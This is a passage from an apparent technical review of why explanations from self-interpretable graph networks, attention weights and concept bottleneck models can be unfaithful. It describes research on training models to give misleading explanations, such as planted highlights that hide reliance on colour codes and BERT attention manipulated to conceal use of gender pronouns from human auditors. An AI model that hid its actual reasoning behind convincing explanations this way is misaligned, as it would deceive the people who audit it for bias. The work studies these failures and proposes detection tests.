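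The penalties do not discourage this. In a graph of 72 nodes, 40 of them blue and 30 red, SMGNN can reach zero classification loss with a size penalty of λ₁/72 by selecting only the violet node. Selecting all 40 blue nodes would make the penalty 40 times as large. In GSAT with r = 0.3, the penalty is about 1.2λ for the violet node and about 48λ for the 40 blue nodes. An explanation must contain at least one node, so none has a lower loss than the violet node alone, although a single blue node could equal it.

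Theorem 1 of the paper generalises the example. It assumes that the graph fully determines the label, that the explanation is not empty, and that each node's score is either 1 or the method's value for "irrelevant" (0 or r). It also assumes that every graph contains the same anchor set, which has a different node for each class. Under these assumptions, an extractor that always selects the correct class's anchor node and a classifier that infers the class from that node can together achieve the lowest possible expected loss, including penalties. The theorem covers GSAT and SMGNN, as well as LRI, GMT-lin and CAL.

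As an additional safeguard, CAL trains another classifier on the unselected part, as complement control does for text, but CAL requires that classifier to be maximally uncertain. The proof still holds because the classifier can satisfy this requirement by ignoring its input and giving every class the same probability.

Real graphs may not all share a set of nodes, so Azzolin and colleagues extended the result to uninformative subgraphs that appear in only some graphs. Each graph must contain at least one of the subgraphs that stand for its class. If these subgraphs are never larger than the true explanation, selecting them gives a loss no higher than selecting the true explanation does. Tasks whose evidence is spread over many nodes are therefore especially vulnerable to uninformative explanations.

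### Planting a false explanation

To see whether networks can learn such explanations in practice, Azzolin and colleagues chose irrelevant nodes for each class and trained models to highlight them. They kept the classification loss but replaced the usual penalties with a term that pushed the chosen nodes' scores to 1 and all other scores to 0.

They used the coloured graphs and three real datasets. In the first real dataset, handwritten digits became graphs of small image patches, and the planted explanation was two background patches whose position depended on the digit. In a dataset of 4,337 molecules, the planted explanation was the hydrogen atoms for one class and the carbon atoms for the other. For short film reviews, it was a comma or a full stop, much like the punctuation codes in text models.

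The researchers trained GSAT, SMGNN and DIR. The theorem does not cover DIR, which always selects a fixed share of the nodes. In 11 of the 12 combinations of network and dataset, the highlights matched the planted explanation with an F1 score above 92%. The exception was SMGNN on the reviews, which scored 59%. The test reviews were shorter than the training reviews, and SMGNN scored 96.5% on reviews like those in training.

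No network lost more than two percentage points of accuracy compared with ordinary training, and two improved considerably. On the digits, DIR's accuracy rose from 41.8% to 94.7% and SMGNN's from 89.9% to 95.3%. The researchers suggest that encoding the label in the explanation can make a task easier to learn. But the training directly rewarded the false explanations, so the experiment doesn't show how often they arise without such a reward.

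The same method can produce false explanations that look convincing. In another version of the digits, the researchers coloured two corner patches according to the correct answer, with the colours standing in for a protected attribute such as sex. They then trained GSAT and SMGNN to highlight only the digit and its surroundings. Both did so almost perfectly and classified nearly every image correctly. When the researchers swapped the colours for those of another class, accuracy fell to 3.4% for GSAT and 0.1% for SMGNN. Accuracy also fell below 10% when they blacked out the digit, so the networks were using both the digit and the colours. Training the networks to give the explanations people expect had hidden their reliance on the colours.

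### Why common metrics accept these explanations

Researchers usually test a highlighted subgraph by changing part of the input. Sufficiency metrics change the rest of the graph and check that the prediction stays the same, while necessity metrics change the highlighted part. Most metrics make only one type of change, and a false explanation can survive it. Suppose the model for coloured graphs highlights the green node in a graph with more red nodes than blue ones:

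- Deleting everything except the green node leaves no red or blue nodes. A tie counts as label 0, so the prediction doesn't change.
- Deleting edges has no effect on the number of red and blue nodes.
- Replacing the rest of the graph with the rest of another graph labelled 0 leaves at least as many red nodes as blue ones.
- Deleting the green node leaves the classifier with nothing to decode, so its prediction changes and the node appears necessary.

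The last result is a problem for necessity metrics in general. The classifier does depend on the green node, but only because the extractor uses the node as a signal.

Azzolin and colleagues measured how often each metric rejected the planted explanations. They allowed 50 changes per graph and rejected an explanation if any change had the wrong effect. Since the explanations were false by design, a good metric should reject nearly all of them. The table gives the percentage rejected, as a range over the three networks, and the last row is the researchers' own test.

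| What the metric changes | Coloured graphs | Digits | Molecules | Reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes the rest of the graph | 12–32 | 65–93 | 21–70 | 8–51 |
| Deletes edges in the rest | 0–11 | 99 | 70–75 | 4–14 |
| Swaps the rest with another graph's | 0–3 | 99 | 99 | 7–14 |
| Deletes the explanation | 15–27 | 38–58 | 4–5 | 9–44 |
| Alters the relevance scores | 5–50 | 91–95 | 55–69 | 23–42 |
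| Extension Sufficiency Test | 48–49 | 100 | 94–97 | 49–62 |

### The Extension Sufficiency Test

If an explanation really is sufficient, restoring any other part of the graph should not affect the prediction. The Extension Sufficiency Test (EST) therefore considers every graph G′ that contains the explanation R and lies within the original graph G. Its score is the largest change in the prediction f:

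EST(R, G) = max d(f(G), f(G′)), over all G′ with R ⊆ G′ ⊆ G

Here d measures the difference between two predictions. With the maximum, one change that produces a large difference is enough to reject an explanation. An average could still be low if most other changes had little effect.

There are too many such graphs to check them all, so in practice the test samples them. It keeps each node outside the explanation with a probability of one half, then does the same for the remaining edges. Testing 50 samples takes 50 runs of the network, while deleting the rest of the graph takes one.

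Even so, 50 samples caught only about half of the false explanations on the coloured graphs, probably because a random sample rarely changes the label when one colour far outnumbers the other. If a graph has 40 blue and 30 red nodes, a random sample has at least as many red nodes as blue ones about 14% of the time, so 50 samples will almost certainly include one that changes the label. With 80 blue and 20 red nodes, the chance per sample is less than one in a billion. When Azzolin and colleagues increased the number of samples for GSAT towards 1,000, the rejection rate rose to about 65%. The other metrics either did not improve with more samples or levelled off at around 17%.

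EST can also reject a good explanation. A random fragment of a molecule may be unlike anything the network saw in training, and the network's prediction may change for that reason alone. The researchers accept this risk because they consider it worse to approve a false explanation.

To estimate the risk, they trained networks to highlight everything relevant, such as the whole digit or all the nodes of the more common colour. EST wrongly rejected about 1% of these explanations on the coloured graphs and between 1% and 7% on the digits. The metric that swaps in part of another graph rejected 76% to 93% on the coloured graphs and 35% to 86% on the digits, which makes its 99% rejection rate on the planted explanations less impressive. The check covers only two datasets and unusually large explanations, and EST may make more mistakes with smaller ones.

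A network can also pass EST by highlighting too much. If the explanation is the entire graph, nothing is left to restore, so the prediction cannot change.

### What training found without planting

Azzolin and colleagues then trained the networks with their usual losses, choosing settings that encouraged short explanations without greatly reducing accuracy. The table leaves out DIR on the digits and molecules, where it failed to learn the task. The last column describes runs that the researchers examined in detail.

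| Task | Network | Accuracy | Rejected by EST | Highlighted nodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured graphs | GSAT | 100.0% | 59.3% | One red or one blue node |
| Coloured graphs | DIR | 98.0% | 70.2% | Violet for one label, a blue node for the other |
| Coloured graphs | SMGNN | 98.9% | 86.8% | Green and violet for one label, nothing for the other |
| Digits | GSAT | 94.7% | 2.4% | The digit and some background |
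| Digits | SMGNN | 86.8% | 99.5% | Background |
| Molecules | GSAT | 80.6% | 64.5% | Individual atoms, such as carbon and nitrogen |
| Molecules | SMGNN | 77.9% | 75.2% | Individual atoms, such as carbon and hydrogen |
| Reviews | GSAT | 84.0% | 0.0% | The entire text |
| Reviews | DIR | 82.5% | 49.5% | Punctuation and function words |
| Reviews | SMGNN | 83.0% | 4.3% | Emotional words |

False explanations therefore arise without anyone deliberately introducing them. SMGNN's behaviour on the coloured graphs was even more extreme than the theorem's example, because the model highlighted nothing when blue nodes were in the majority. The theorem excludes empty explanations, but here the absence of a highlight was enough to signal the label, and it incurred a smaller penalty than selecting a node.

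A high rejection rate does not always mean that a network has learned a code, though. On the coloured graphs, GSAT highlighted a single red node for label 0 and a single blue node for label 1. These are the trivial explanations that Azzolin and colleagues described in 2025. They show relevant colours, but not that the network has to compare all the red and blue nodes. Nobody has a complete list of the features that determine the molecules' labels, so it is harder to say what the highlights leave out there.

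GSAT had a low rejection rate on the reviews only because it highlighted every word. Its highlights on the digits and SMGNN's on the reviews are better evidence that training can find informative explanations. SMGNN highlighted words such as "preachy" and "poorly", even though every review also contained a comma and a full stop that it could have used as a code.

The theorem doesn't determine which of these outcomes will occur, because other explanations may also reach the lowest loss and training may stop short of it. With the same form of objective, SMGNN highlighted emotional words in the reviews but background in the digits. The strength of its penalties may partly explain this. For the digits, the researchers made the penalties a hundred times stronger than in the models they used for comparison in the planting experiment, but for the reviews they left them unchanged. They did not report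 how SMGNN's highlights on the digits changed as the penalties increased, so the cause remains uncertain.

Results on other datasets are more encouraging. Tai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Inconsistency Arises in GNN Explanations and How to Exploit It*, tested networks on synthetic graphs in which one of two small patterns determines the label. They measured how well the relevance scores ranked the pattern's edges above all others, on a scale where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect. Both GSAT and SMGNN scored 99.3%. As the coloured patches showed, agreement with the known pattern does not prove that an explanation is faithful, but these networks evidently had not learned to highlight irrelevant edges.

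The same researchers found that very strong penalties reduced SMGNN's accuracy from around 95% to 81% and made the scores of the important edges depend more on changes in the edges around them. In *Redundancy Undermines the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2025) found that weak penalties let irrelevant edges into the explanation, and that networks trained from different random seeds then gave inconsistent explanations.

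The remedies for text models do not transfer easily to graphs. Jethani and colleagues trained their predictor on randomly masked inputs, but randomly deleting nodes from a coloured graph can change which colour is more common, so the original label may no longer be correct. Liu and colleagues' attacker works only if the evidence for a class appears more often in that class, but a graph labelled 0 can contain any number of blue nodes if it has enough red ones. Sharing one network between the extractor and the classifier helped in text models. GSAT already does this, but EST still rejected most of its explanations for the coloured graphs and molecules.

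Another approach is to run the network again on its own explanation and check whether it selects the same parts. Tai, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency Improves the Trustworthiness of Self-Interpretable GNNs*, argue that this property is closely tied to faithfulness and add it to the training objective. Tai, Liu and colleagues instead use it after training, by lowering the scores of edges that change on the second run. This improved agreement with the known explanations in all 16 combinations of network and dataset, by up to 3.9 percentage points. But this check would not expose every code. In the red-and-blue example, an extractor given only the green node would find a tie and select green again.

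## Attention weights with the same output

Graph networks and rationale models need an extra component to produce highlights. Most language models already compute something similar through attention, which gives each position in a text a weight. The weights are never negative and add up to 1, so a researcher can display them as a heat map and read the darkest words as the reasons for the answer. The model also uses these weights to compute the answer, unlike the output of a separate explanation head. Many papers therefore treated attention weights as explanations, until a series of experiments in 2019 cast doubt on the practice.

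### A weighted average

In the usual design, attention represents each of the n tokens in a text (words or pieces of words) by a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. The position that collects the information has a query vector q. A token's weight depends on how well its key matches the query, and the output o is the weighted average of the values:

α_i = exp(q·k_i / √m) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √m)

o = Σ α_i v_i

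Here m is the number of entries in a key. The rest of the model receives o but not the weights, so two sets of weights with the same o lead to the same answer and the same task loss.

Suppose three words have the values 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both give an output of 2, but a heat map of the first highlights only the middle word, while a heat map of the second highlights only the other two. Any weights of the form (t, 1 − 2t, t) also give 2, for t between 0 and 0.5.

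Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, counted the independent directions in which attention weights can, in general, change without affecting the output. Let δ_i be the change in the weight of token i, and let each value vector v_i have d entries. The output stays the same if Σ δ_i v_i = 0, which is d equations, and the weights still add up to 1 if Σ δ_i = 0, which is one more. A text of n tokens has n unknowns, so there are at least n − d − 1 such directions. The example has three words and one-entry values, which leaves one direction, (1, −2, 1). An attention head in BERT has 64-entry values, so a 512-token text leaves at least 447.

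The new weights also can't be negative. The formula for α_i always gives a number above zero, so the weights can move at least a little in any of these directions, until one weight reaches zero. From (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), for instance, they can move as far as (0.5, 0, 0.5) one way and (0, 1, 0) the other. If one token has almost all the weight, there may be hardly any room to move. An output of exactly 1 requires the weights (1, 0, 0), since any weight on the other two tokens would raise the average.

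With longer texts, attention weights can vary in more ways without changing the output. Joshi, Dixit and colleagues point out in *Inference Time Context Sparsity* (2026) that an output vector would need about a million entries to distinguish every possible set of weights over a million tokens.

Brunner and colleagues proposed subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output, and called the remainder effective attention. In the three-word example, both (0, 1, 0) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) have the effective attention (1/7, 2/7, 3/7). Effective attention is unique for a given output, but it no longer adds up to 1, and the third word gets the largest value even when all the original weight was on the second. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) offers a version that remains a probability distribution, though uniqueness alone does not make a set of numbers a good explanation.

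The algebra also doesn't show whether any parameter setting would produce the alternative weights and still give the same answers to all inputs. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) notes that the dimension of the key vectors also matters, because the weights must come from matching queries with keys. A head may therefore have less freedom to vary its weights than the count of directions suggests.

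### Alternative weights for one text at a time

Jain and Wallace (2019) reasoned in *Attention is not Explanation* that if attention weights explain an answer, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and different weights should lead to different answers. Most of their models had a recurrent encoder, which reads a text in both directions and turns each word into a vector that also reflects the words around it. A single attention layer then averaged these vectors.

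They first compared the weights with gradients, which measure how strongly the answer responds to a small change in each word. On film reviews, the rankings of words by weight and by gradient had a correlation of 0.37, where 0 means no relation and 1 means the same order. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65.

"Attention is not Explanation" then changed the attention weights of trained models and kept everything else fixed. For each text, it shuffled the weights 100 times, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by at most 0.01. One review ended by calling the film a waste of time. The original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave the review a 1% chance of being positive with either set. Shuffling this review's weights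 typically changed the output by only 0.006.

Jain and Wallace found alternative attention weights that gave nearly the same output for a large share of texts. The main exception was medical notes from which the model inferred diabetes. Changing the weights on these notes usually changed the answer. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words in the notes are very strong evidence, so the predicted probability drops if the model gives those words too little weight.

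The algebra makes these results less surprising. A model that sorts reviews into two classes turns o into a single number, so the values effectively have one entry each, as in the three-word example. The film reviews had 179 tokens on average, and a review of that length leaves 177 directions in which the weights can change without changing that number. Jain and Wallace acknowledged that the attention layer itself might be unlikely to produce the weights they found.

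In *Is Attention Interpretable?*, Serrano and Smith (2019) removed items from the average instead of inventing new weights. They set an item's weight to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1, and checked whether the model's decision changed. Their main models sorted reviews and questions into five or ten classes, using a final attention layer that weighted whole sentences. In 8% to 12% of cases, removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision but removing a random sentence did not. In 84% to 90% of cases, neither removal changed it. This is partly because documents contain redundant information. Several sentences in a question about sport, for example, may each reveal the topic.

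A large weight can also have little effect for a purely arithmetical reason. Removing item i changes the output by

α_i (o − v_i) / (1 − α_i)

Removing an item therefore has little effect if its value is close to the average. With the values 1, 2 and 3 and the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2), removing the middle word leaves the output at 2, even though that word has the largest weight. Removing the first word raises the output to 2.25.

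Serrano and Smith next removed items in order of attention weight, highest first, until the decision changed, and compared this with an order based on gradients. If attention ranked importance well, few removals would be enough. In every model with an encoder, the gradient order needed fewer removals at least 1.6 times as often as the attention order did. The attention order still did better than a random order in many cases, so they describe attention as a noisy indicator of importance.

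### Training models to attend elsewhere

In *Attention is not not Explanation*, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected that Jain and Wallace had separated the weights from the parameters that compute them. Choosing new weights for each text does not show that any model would produce them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that an explanation is not false just because another one exists.

They first checked whether the tasks needed attention. When they gave every word equal weight, performance on two news tasks fell by less than one percentage point. They dropped these tasks because the choice of weights can explain little about a model that does nearly as well with equal weights. Next, they trained eight networks from different random seeds. The networks' weights were similar on short film reviews but varied widely on notes about patients without diabetes, even though nobody had tried to make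 them differ.

Finally, they trained a new network to imitate the original's predictions while moving its attention away from the original's. Its loss was the difference in predictions minus λ times the difference in attention. With λ set to 0.001, it matched or nearly matched the original on three of four tasks. It did worse on the diabetes task, but a lower λ restored its performance and still gave it clearly different attention weights.

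Wiegreffe and Pinter also gave both networks' attention weights to a simpler model that reads each word without its context. The table shows each model's F1 score for identifying the positive class.

| Task | Original network | Equal weights | Network trained to differ | Simple model with original weights | Simple model with the differing weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 77.5 | 70.6 | 69.0 | 75.3 | 50.3 |
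| Type of anaemia | 93.8 | 89.9 | 93.8 | 93.1 | 93.2 |
| Short film reviews | 83.1 | 82.2 | 81.5 | 82.4 | 59.2 |
| Long film reviews | 90.2 | 87.9 | 90.5 | 90.5 | 70.0 |

The third column of scores confirms that the loss can leave attention weights underdetermined, because one set of parameters produced different weights for a whole dataset. But the weights could vary less than in Jain and Wallace's search, and how much they can vary seems to depend on the task. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports that the same training method failed to produce different weights for question answering and for judging whether one sentence follows from another.

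Wiegreffe and Pinter took the last two columns as evidence that ordinary attention captures something meaningful. The simple model benefits only if the weights fall on words that are informative on their own, and the original weights were much better at picking out such words on three tasks. But the full network may have used a word's position for information that its encoder had moved there from other words. The test therefore shows that ordinary weights often pick out useful words, but not that the network relied on those words.

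Two networks can have different attention weights and the same output without either set of weights being unfaithful. As with the two lending formulas that divided the credit between income and postcode, each network might really compute its answers in the way its weights suggest. Showing that attention can mislead requires finding a model that relies on words to which it gives almost no weight.

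Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained such models. They chose words that a model needed for its task, such as pronouns for identifying the gender of a person in a biography, and added a penalty to the task loss:

−λ ln(1 − s)

Here, s is the share of attention on the chosen words. The penalty is zero when s is 0 and grows without limit as s approaches 1.

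With ordinary training, BERT gave pronouns an average of 80.8% of the attention that its final classification drew on, and identified every person's gender correctly. With the penalty, the pronouns' share fell below 0.001%, but accuracy was still 99.9%. A BERT model that never received the pronouns reached only 72.8%, so the penalised model must have been using them. In one test, however, the penalty applied to an entire film review, which was followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and a recurrent model's accuracy fell from 76.9% to about 61%.

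Pruthi and colleagues found two ways that models got around the penalty. A recurrent encoder could copy information from the pronouns to neighbouring positions before the attention step. Setting the pronouns' weights to exactly zero after training still left such a model with more than 99% accuracy. A model without an encoder could not copy information this way, and its accuracy fell to about 50% when the weights were set to zero. It had instead learned longer vectors for the pronouns. A weight of 0.01 on a vector of length 100 adds as much to the average as a weight of 0.5 on a vector of length 2.

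The manipulated weights also misled people. Three graduate students judged from highlighted biographies whether gender had influenced a model's guess that the person was a surgeon or another kind of physician. They thought it had in 66% of cases with ordinary attention and in none with the manipulated attention, although both models relied on gender and were about 96% accurate. They rated the manipulated highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones (2.67 and 3.00 out of 4). The study was small and, as with the planted graph explanations, training directly rewarded the misleading weights. But it shows that low attention to a word is poor evidence that a model ignores it, which matters because researchers had used attention to check occupation classifiers for gender bias.

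### A position is not a word

Whether the weights are unique is a separate question from whether they measure the importance of the original words. In the three-word example, each value belongs to a single word, but the weights are not unique. BERT's weights may be unique for a short text, but after the first layer each position holds a mixture of words. A heat map that prints a deep layer's weights over the original text doesn't show this mixing.

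Brunner and colleagues estimated how much BERT mixes information between positions by measuring how sensitive each position's vector was to each input word. After the first layer, the word originally at a position typically accounted for 30.6% of the total sensitivity. This share fell to 14.4% by the sixth layer and 10.7% after the twelfth. In the last two layers, another word had a larger share than the original at 30% of positions.

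A vector can still reveal which word it started from, even when it depends mostly on other words. The inputs averaged 58 tokens, so the original word's 10.7% contribution is about six times an equal share. Brunner and colleagues also identified the original word from last-layer vectors 93% of the time, by applying a learned linear transformation and finding the nearest word in the same input.

Mixing helps explain the earlier results. In Jain and Wallace's experiments, attention weights agreed much better with gradients when the model processed each word separately. Serrano and Smith found that decisions changed after fewer removals if the encoder combined only neighbouring words, and after fewer still if there was no encoder. Without an encoder, attention ranked importance about as well as gradients, or better. *LLMs Explain't* (2026) raises the same concern about current language models,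 whose many layers make it unclear whether a vector in a late layer still represents a particular word.

### Evidence from current language models

The disputed experiments mostly used recurrent networks with one attention layer. Current language models are transformers, which have many attention heads in each layer. Researchers now know more about what a weight in such a head means.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026), in *Contribution Weights*, measured how much each token adds to a layer's output. For a single head, the measure is

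c_i = α_i (v_i·o) / (o·o)

A token contributes a lot if it has a high weight and a long value vector that points in the same direction as the output. The contributions add up to 1, but some can be negative. In Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, attention weights alone explained 5.5% of the variation in contributions. This rose to 44.9% without the first token of each text, and to 83.4% when the calculation also included the direction of the value vectors.

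The researchers also removed tokens from four language models and measured the effect on next-word prediction. Of the four measures they compared, contributions were the best at identifying the important tokens and raw attention weights were the worst. But using contributions instead of raw weights does not make the explanation unique. In the three-word example, the weights (0, 1, 0) give contributions of 0, 1 and 0, while (0.5, 0, 0.5) gives 0.25, 0 and 0.75. Contributions also describe the output of only one layer, and later layers may use that output in different ways or not at all.

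The first token often receives a lot of attention, whatever it is. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. A head's weights must add up to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant to it. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) describes how the head can then put most of its weight on a token whose value vector is close to zero, so the token adds almost nothing to the head's output. In that case, a high weight indicates that the head is doing very little. But Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that sinks still have some effect. The sinks' value vectors tend to point away from those of other tokens, and shrinking them made Llama's predictions worse.

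Attention weights can still help to identify influential text if experiments determine which heads to trust. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, give the example of a small model that answered a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head gave high weights to the distances of the three field goals that the answer mentioned, while two others highlighted seemingly unrelated text. The researchers therefore scored each source, such as a sentence, by

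score = Σ θ_h A_h

where A_h is the attention from head h to that source and θ_h is a coefficient for the head. To learn the coefficients, they removed random parts of many training texts and measured how the probability of the model's response changed.

On new texts, the method predicted the effects of removal about as well as methods that repeat the removals for every text, and it was several times faster. Simply averaging all the heads was often quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies the same idea to image regions that influence a model's written reasoning. Attention carries information about influence, but the evidence for how to interpret it comes from the removal experiments.

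Joshi and colleagues provide further evidence that high weights matter. In tests of 20 language models, they limited attention to the tokens with the highest weights while the models were writing. With only one token in fifty available, Qwen3.5-27B stayed within two points of its normal scores on tests of retrieval, mathematics and coding. The much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B fell from 60 to 38 on a difficult retrieval test. A method that also sampled tokens at random almost restored its score, which suggests that many low weights can matter together.

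Even in the larger model, the other 98% of the words may have influenced the answer. The model read the prompt with full attention, and the restriction applied only while it wrote, so the remaining vectors could already contain information from the dropped words. Each head could also choose different tokens at every step. Ruling out a word's direct influence would require blocking attention to it in every layer, as some training methods do with the whole prompt.

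## Extra information passing through concept scores

Highlights and attention weights point to parts of the input, but people still have to work out what is important about them. Concept bottleneck models explain an answer through named properties. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained such a model to grade arthritis from knee X-rays. The model first scored ten features that radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint, then computed the grade from those scores alone.

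### From input to concepts to answer

A concept encoder turns the input into a score for each concept, and a label predictor turns the scores into an answer. The training data give the correct value of every concept as well as the correct answer, so the encoder has a concept loss of its own. If a concept is present and the encoder gives it a probability of p, the concept loss is −ln p. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two networks:

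- **Independent:** the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the predictor learns from the true concepts. The predictor receives the encoder's scores only once the model is in use.
- **Sequential:** the encoder learns from the concept labels, and the predictor then learns from the encoder's scores.
- **Joint:** both networks learn together by minimising the task loss plus λ times the sum of the concept losses.

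On the X-rays, all three versions did slightly better than an ordinary network without concepts. On photographs of 200 bird species, with 112 concepts such as wing colour, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of the birds, the other two about 24%, and an ordinary network 17.5%. The joint model did better than the other two because it could adjust its concept scores to improve its answers.

The design is meant to let people correct the model. If a radiologist notices that a supposed bone spur is a flaw in the image, she can change the bone spur score, and the predictor will compute a new grade. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections by replacing scores with the labels in the dataset. Replacing two of the ten concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. But corrections slightly increased the error of a joint model with λ set to only 0.01, whose scores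 matched the true concepts less well.

### Two correct scores that reveal the answer

Leakage can explain why a true correction makes an answer worse. Suppose a model has to distinguish sparrows from bats, which are equally common in its data, and its only concept is "has wings". The correct value is "yes" for every picture. The encoder gives sparrows a score of 0.95 and bats a score of 0.75. Both scores count as "yes", so the encoder's concept accuracy is 100%. But a predictor that answers "sparrow" above 0.85 and "bat" below it is always right, because the scores also separate the two animals. If someone corrects a bat's score to 1, the true value, the predictor wrongly answers "sparrow".

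The concept loss is −ln 0.95 = 0.051 for a sparrow and −ln 0.75 = 0.288 for a bat, an average of 0.169. If the encoder gave every picture 0.95, the average would be 0.051, so the gap between the scores raises it by 0.118. But the gap also lets the task loss fall from ln 2 = 0.693, the best possible result from guessing, to almost zero. In joint training, the gap therefore lowers the total loss whenever λ is below about 5.9. With λ at 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues also used for the birds, the higher concept loss adds only 0.001 to the total.

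Raising λ penalizes leakage more heavily, but the encoder can still leak information through a smaller gap between scores. The loss for scores of 0.95 and 0.94 is only 0.005 higher than for two scores of 0.95, and a predictor with a sharp enough threshold can still distinguish 0.94 from 0.95.

Suppose a person checks a picture of a bat, confirms that it has wings, and raises the wing score from 0.75 to 1. The new score is above the threshold, so the model changes its answer to "sparrow". Like the lender's shuffled reasons, the wing score determines the answer, but its name doesn't describe all the information it carries.

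### The first demonstrations

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) found in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* that a jointly trained model had learned information about the answer in the layers before its concept layer. They also used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel affects a score. For the concept "leg colour", none of the maps picked out the bird's leg, even with independent training. Koh and colleagues had given all birds of a species the same concept labels, which may have contributed to this. An encoder could then score the legs correctly by recognising the species from other parts of the bird.

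In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues showed that leakage doesn't require joint training. They trained an encoder to recognise two concepts in handwritten digits, "is a four" and "is a five", using images that contained no fours or fives. They then fixed the encoder and trained a predictor to decide from its two scores whether each digit was odd or even. Both true labels were "no" for every image, so using the true labels alone, the predictor would have been right half the time, but with the encoder's scores it was right 69% of the time.

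The encoder was not trained to pass on information about whether digits were odd or even. But a concept score depends on how close an image is to the boundary between "four" and "not a four", so it also reflects what the rest of the image looks like. For instance, a nine may get a slightly higher score for "four" than a zero. The predictor learned to use such differences. Even meaningless concepts that the researchers defined at random carried this kind of information.

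In another experiment, the answer was "yes" if at least two of three independent numbers were positive, but the model had concepts for only two of them. When those two had the same sign, they determined the answer. In the other half of cases, the answer depended on the third number. A predictor using the true values of the two concepts could therefore rank a random "yes" case above a random "no" case at most 87.5% of the time, counting ties as half. The jointly trained model reached 99.9%, and each of its two concept scores also carried information about the third number.

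Mahinpei and colleagues then gave the model an extra, unnamed score to hold the missing information. The two named scores still leaked, and the extra score did not reliably represent the third number. Removing correlations between concepts didn't prevent leakage either, because two quantities can be uncorrelated and still depend on each other.

### Measuring leakage

Concept accuracy cannot reveal leakage if, as with the sparrows and bats, every score is on the correct side of 0.5. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed two measures that compare the information in a score with the information in the true concept. The concepts-task leakage of concept i is

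CTL_i = max(0, [I(ĉ_i; y) − I(c_i; y)] / H(y))

Here ĉ_i is the score, c_i is the true value of the concept and y is the correct answer. In the example, "has wings" gives no information about the animal, so I(c_i; y) = 0. The score identifies the animal completely, so I(ĉ_i; y) = H(y) and the leakage is 1, the highest possible value. Interconcept leakage similarly measures whether the scores for two concepts share more information than the concepts themselves do.

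In one test, Parisini and colleagues compared two joint models that identified every concept and every answer correctly on synthetic images of shapes. They then replaced all the scores with the true concepts. The model with λ = 0.1 was still always right, but the one with λ = 0.01 was right only about a third of the time. The new measures detected this difference. Across eight datasets, the correlation between concepts-task leakage and the accuracy models lost after this replacement was between 0.49 and 0.84.

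Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure all the scores together:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

This is the information the scores add about the answer for someone who already knows the true concepts. It can detect codes that concepts-task leakage misses. For example, if a model gives two concepts matching scores for sparrows and different scores for bats, each score may reveal nothing on its own. However, researchers have to estimate both terms by training classifiers, and on small datasets the estimate sometimes fell below zero, which is impossible for the true value. Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure mainly on artificial data in which they controlled the amount of leakage.

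Parisini and colleagues also used their measures to look for causes of leakage. Leakage was higher when λ was low, and when scores could take any value instead of staying between 0 and 1. Removing concepts that the task needed increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a predictor too simple for the task increased it in 7 of 9, because the encoder then had to do part of the predictor's computation. Raising λ reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and very high values could prevent a model from learning the task.

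### Keeping other information out of a score

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, trace leakage to the form of the concept loss. Let Z_j be the model's score for concept C_j. Since the encoder computes the score from the input X alone, the information in the score has two parts:

I(Z_j; X) = I(Z_j; C_j) + I(Z_j; X | C_j)

I(Z_j; C_j) is the information the score carries about its concept, and the concept loss rewards the encoder for increasing it. I(Z_j; X | C_j) is everything else the score conveys about the input. Nothing in the loss reduces this part, and the task loss rewards the encoder for keeping whatever helps with the answer. A score could even encode the whole input and still predict its concept perfectly.

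Almudévar and colleagues therefore add a penalty on I(Z_j; X | C_j). They can't compute this quantity directly, so they minimise an upper bound:

I(Z_j; X | C_j) ≤ E[ KL( p(z_j | x) ‖ q(z_j | c_j) ) ]

Here p(z_j | x) is the distribution of scores for a particular input, and q(z_j | c_j) is the distribution predicted from the concept's true value alone. The KL divergence measures how far apart the two are. Sparrows and bats both have wings, so q is the same for both. If their wing scores have different distributions, q can't match both, so the penalty is above zero.

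The calculation becomes simple if both distributions are normal with the same variance σ². Apart from a constant, the KL divergence is then

(m − t)² / 2σ²

where m is the encoder's average score for the input and t is a target. Almudévar and colleagues set t to 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent, with σ = 1. Expressed as log-odds, the sparrow's score of 0.95 is 2.94 and the bat's 0.75 is 1.10, so the penalties are 0.002 and 1.81. The encoder can still narrow the gap, but the model adds random noise to every score during training, which makes a small gap hard for the predictor to detect. The fixed targets also make corrections straightforward, because a person who confirms that a concept is present can simply set its score to 3.

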